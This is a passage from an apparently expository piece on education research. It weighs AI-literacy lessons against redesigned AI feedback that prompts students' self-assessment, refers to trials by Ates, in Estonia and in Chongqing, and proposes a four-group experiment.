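A trial comparing instruction with design would have to randomly assign some students to AI literacy lessons and others to redesigned feedback, then test them all without AI. Comparing separate studies is a poor substitute, because Ates's students used the redesigned feedback for about six weeks, while the Estonian students' instruction was about four minutes of reading.

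Every group with AI feedback in Ates's trial also had training in generative AI, so the trial shows what self-assessment can add to instruction, but not whether self-assessment alone would have worked as well. The Chongqing trial of the TRACE procedure, which has not yet reported results, combines instruction and design more closely. It could show whether the combination works, but not which part mattered.

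A better experiment would have four groups: ordinary AI feedback, ordinary feedback with lessons, redesigned feedback, and redesigned feedback with lessons. After a semester, the researchers would remove the prompts and have every student write two new essays, one without AI to measure what they had learned, and one with an ordinary chatbot available to see whether they still checked their own draft first without being made to.
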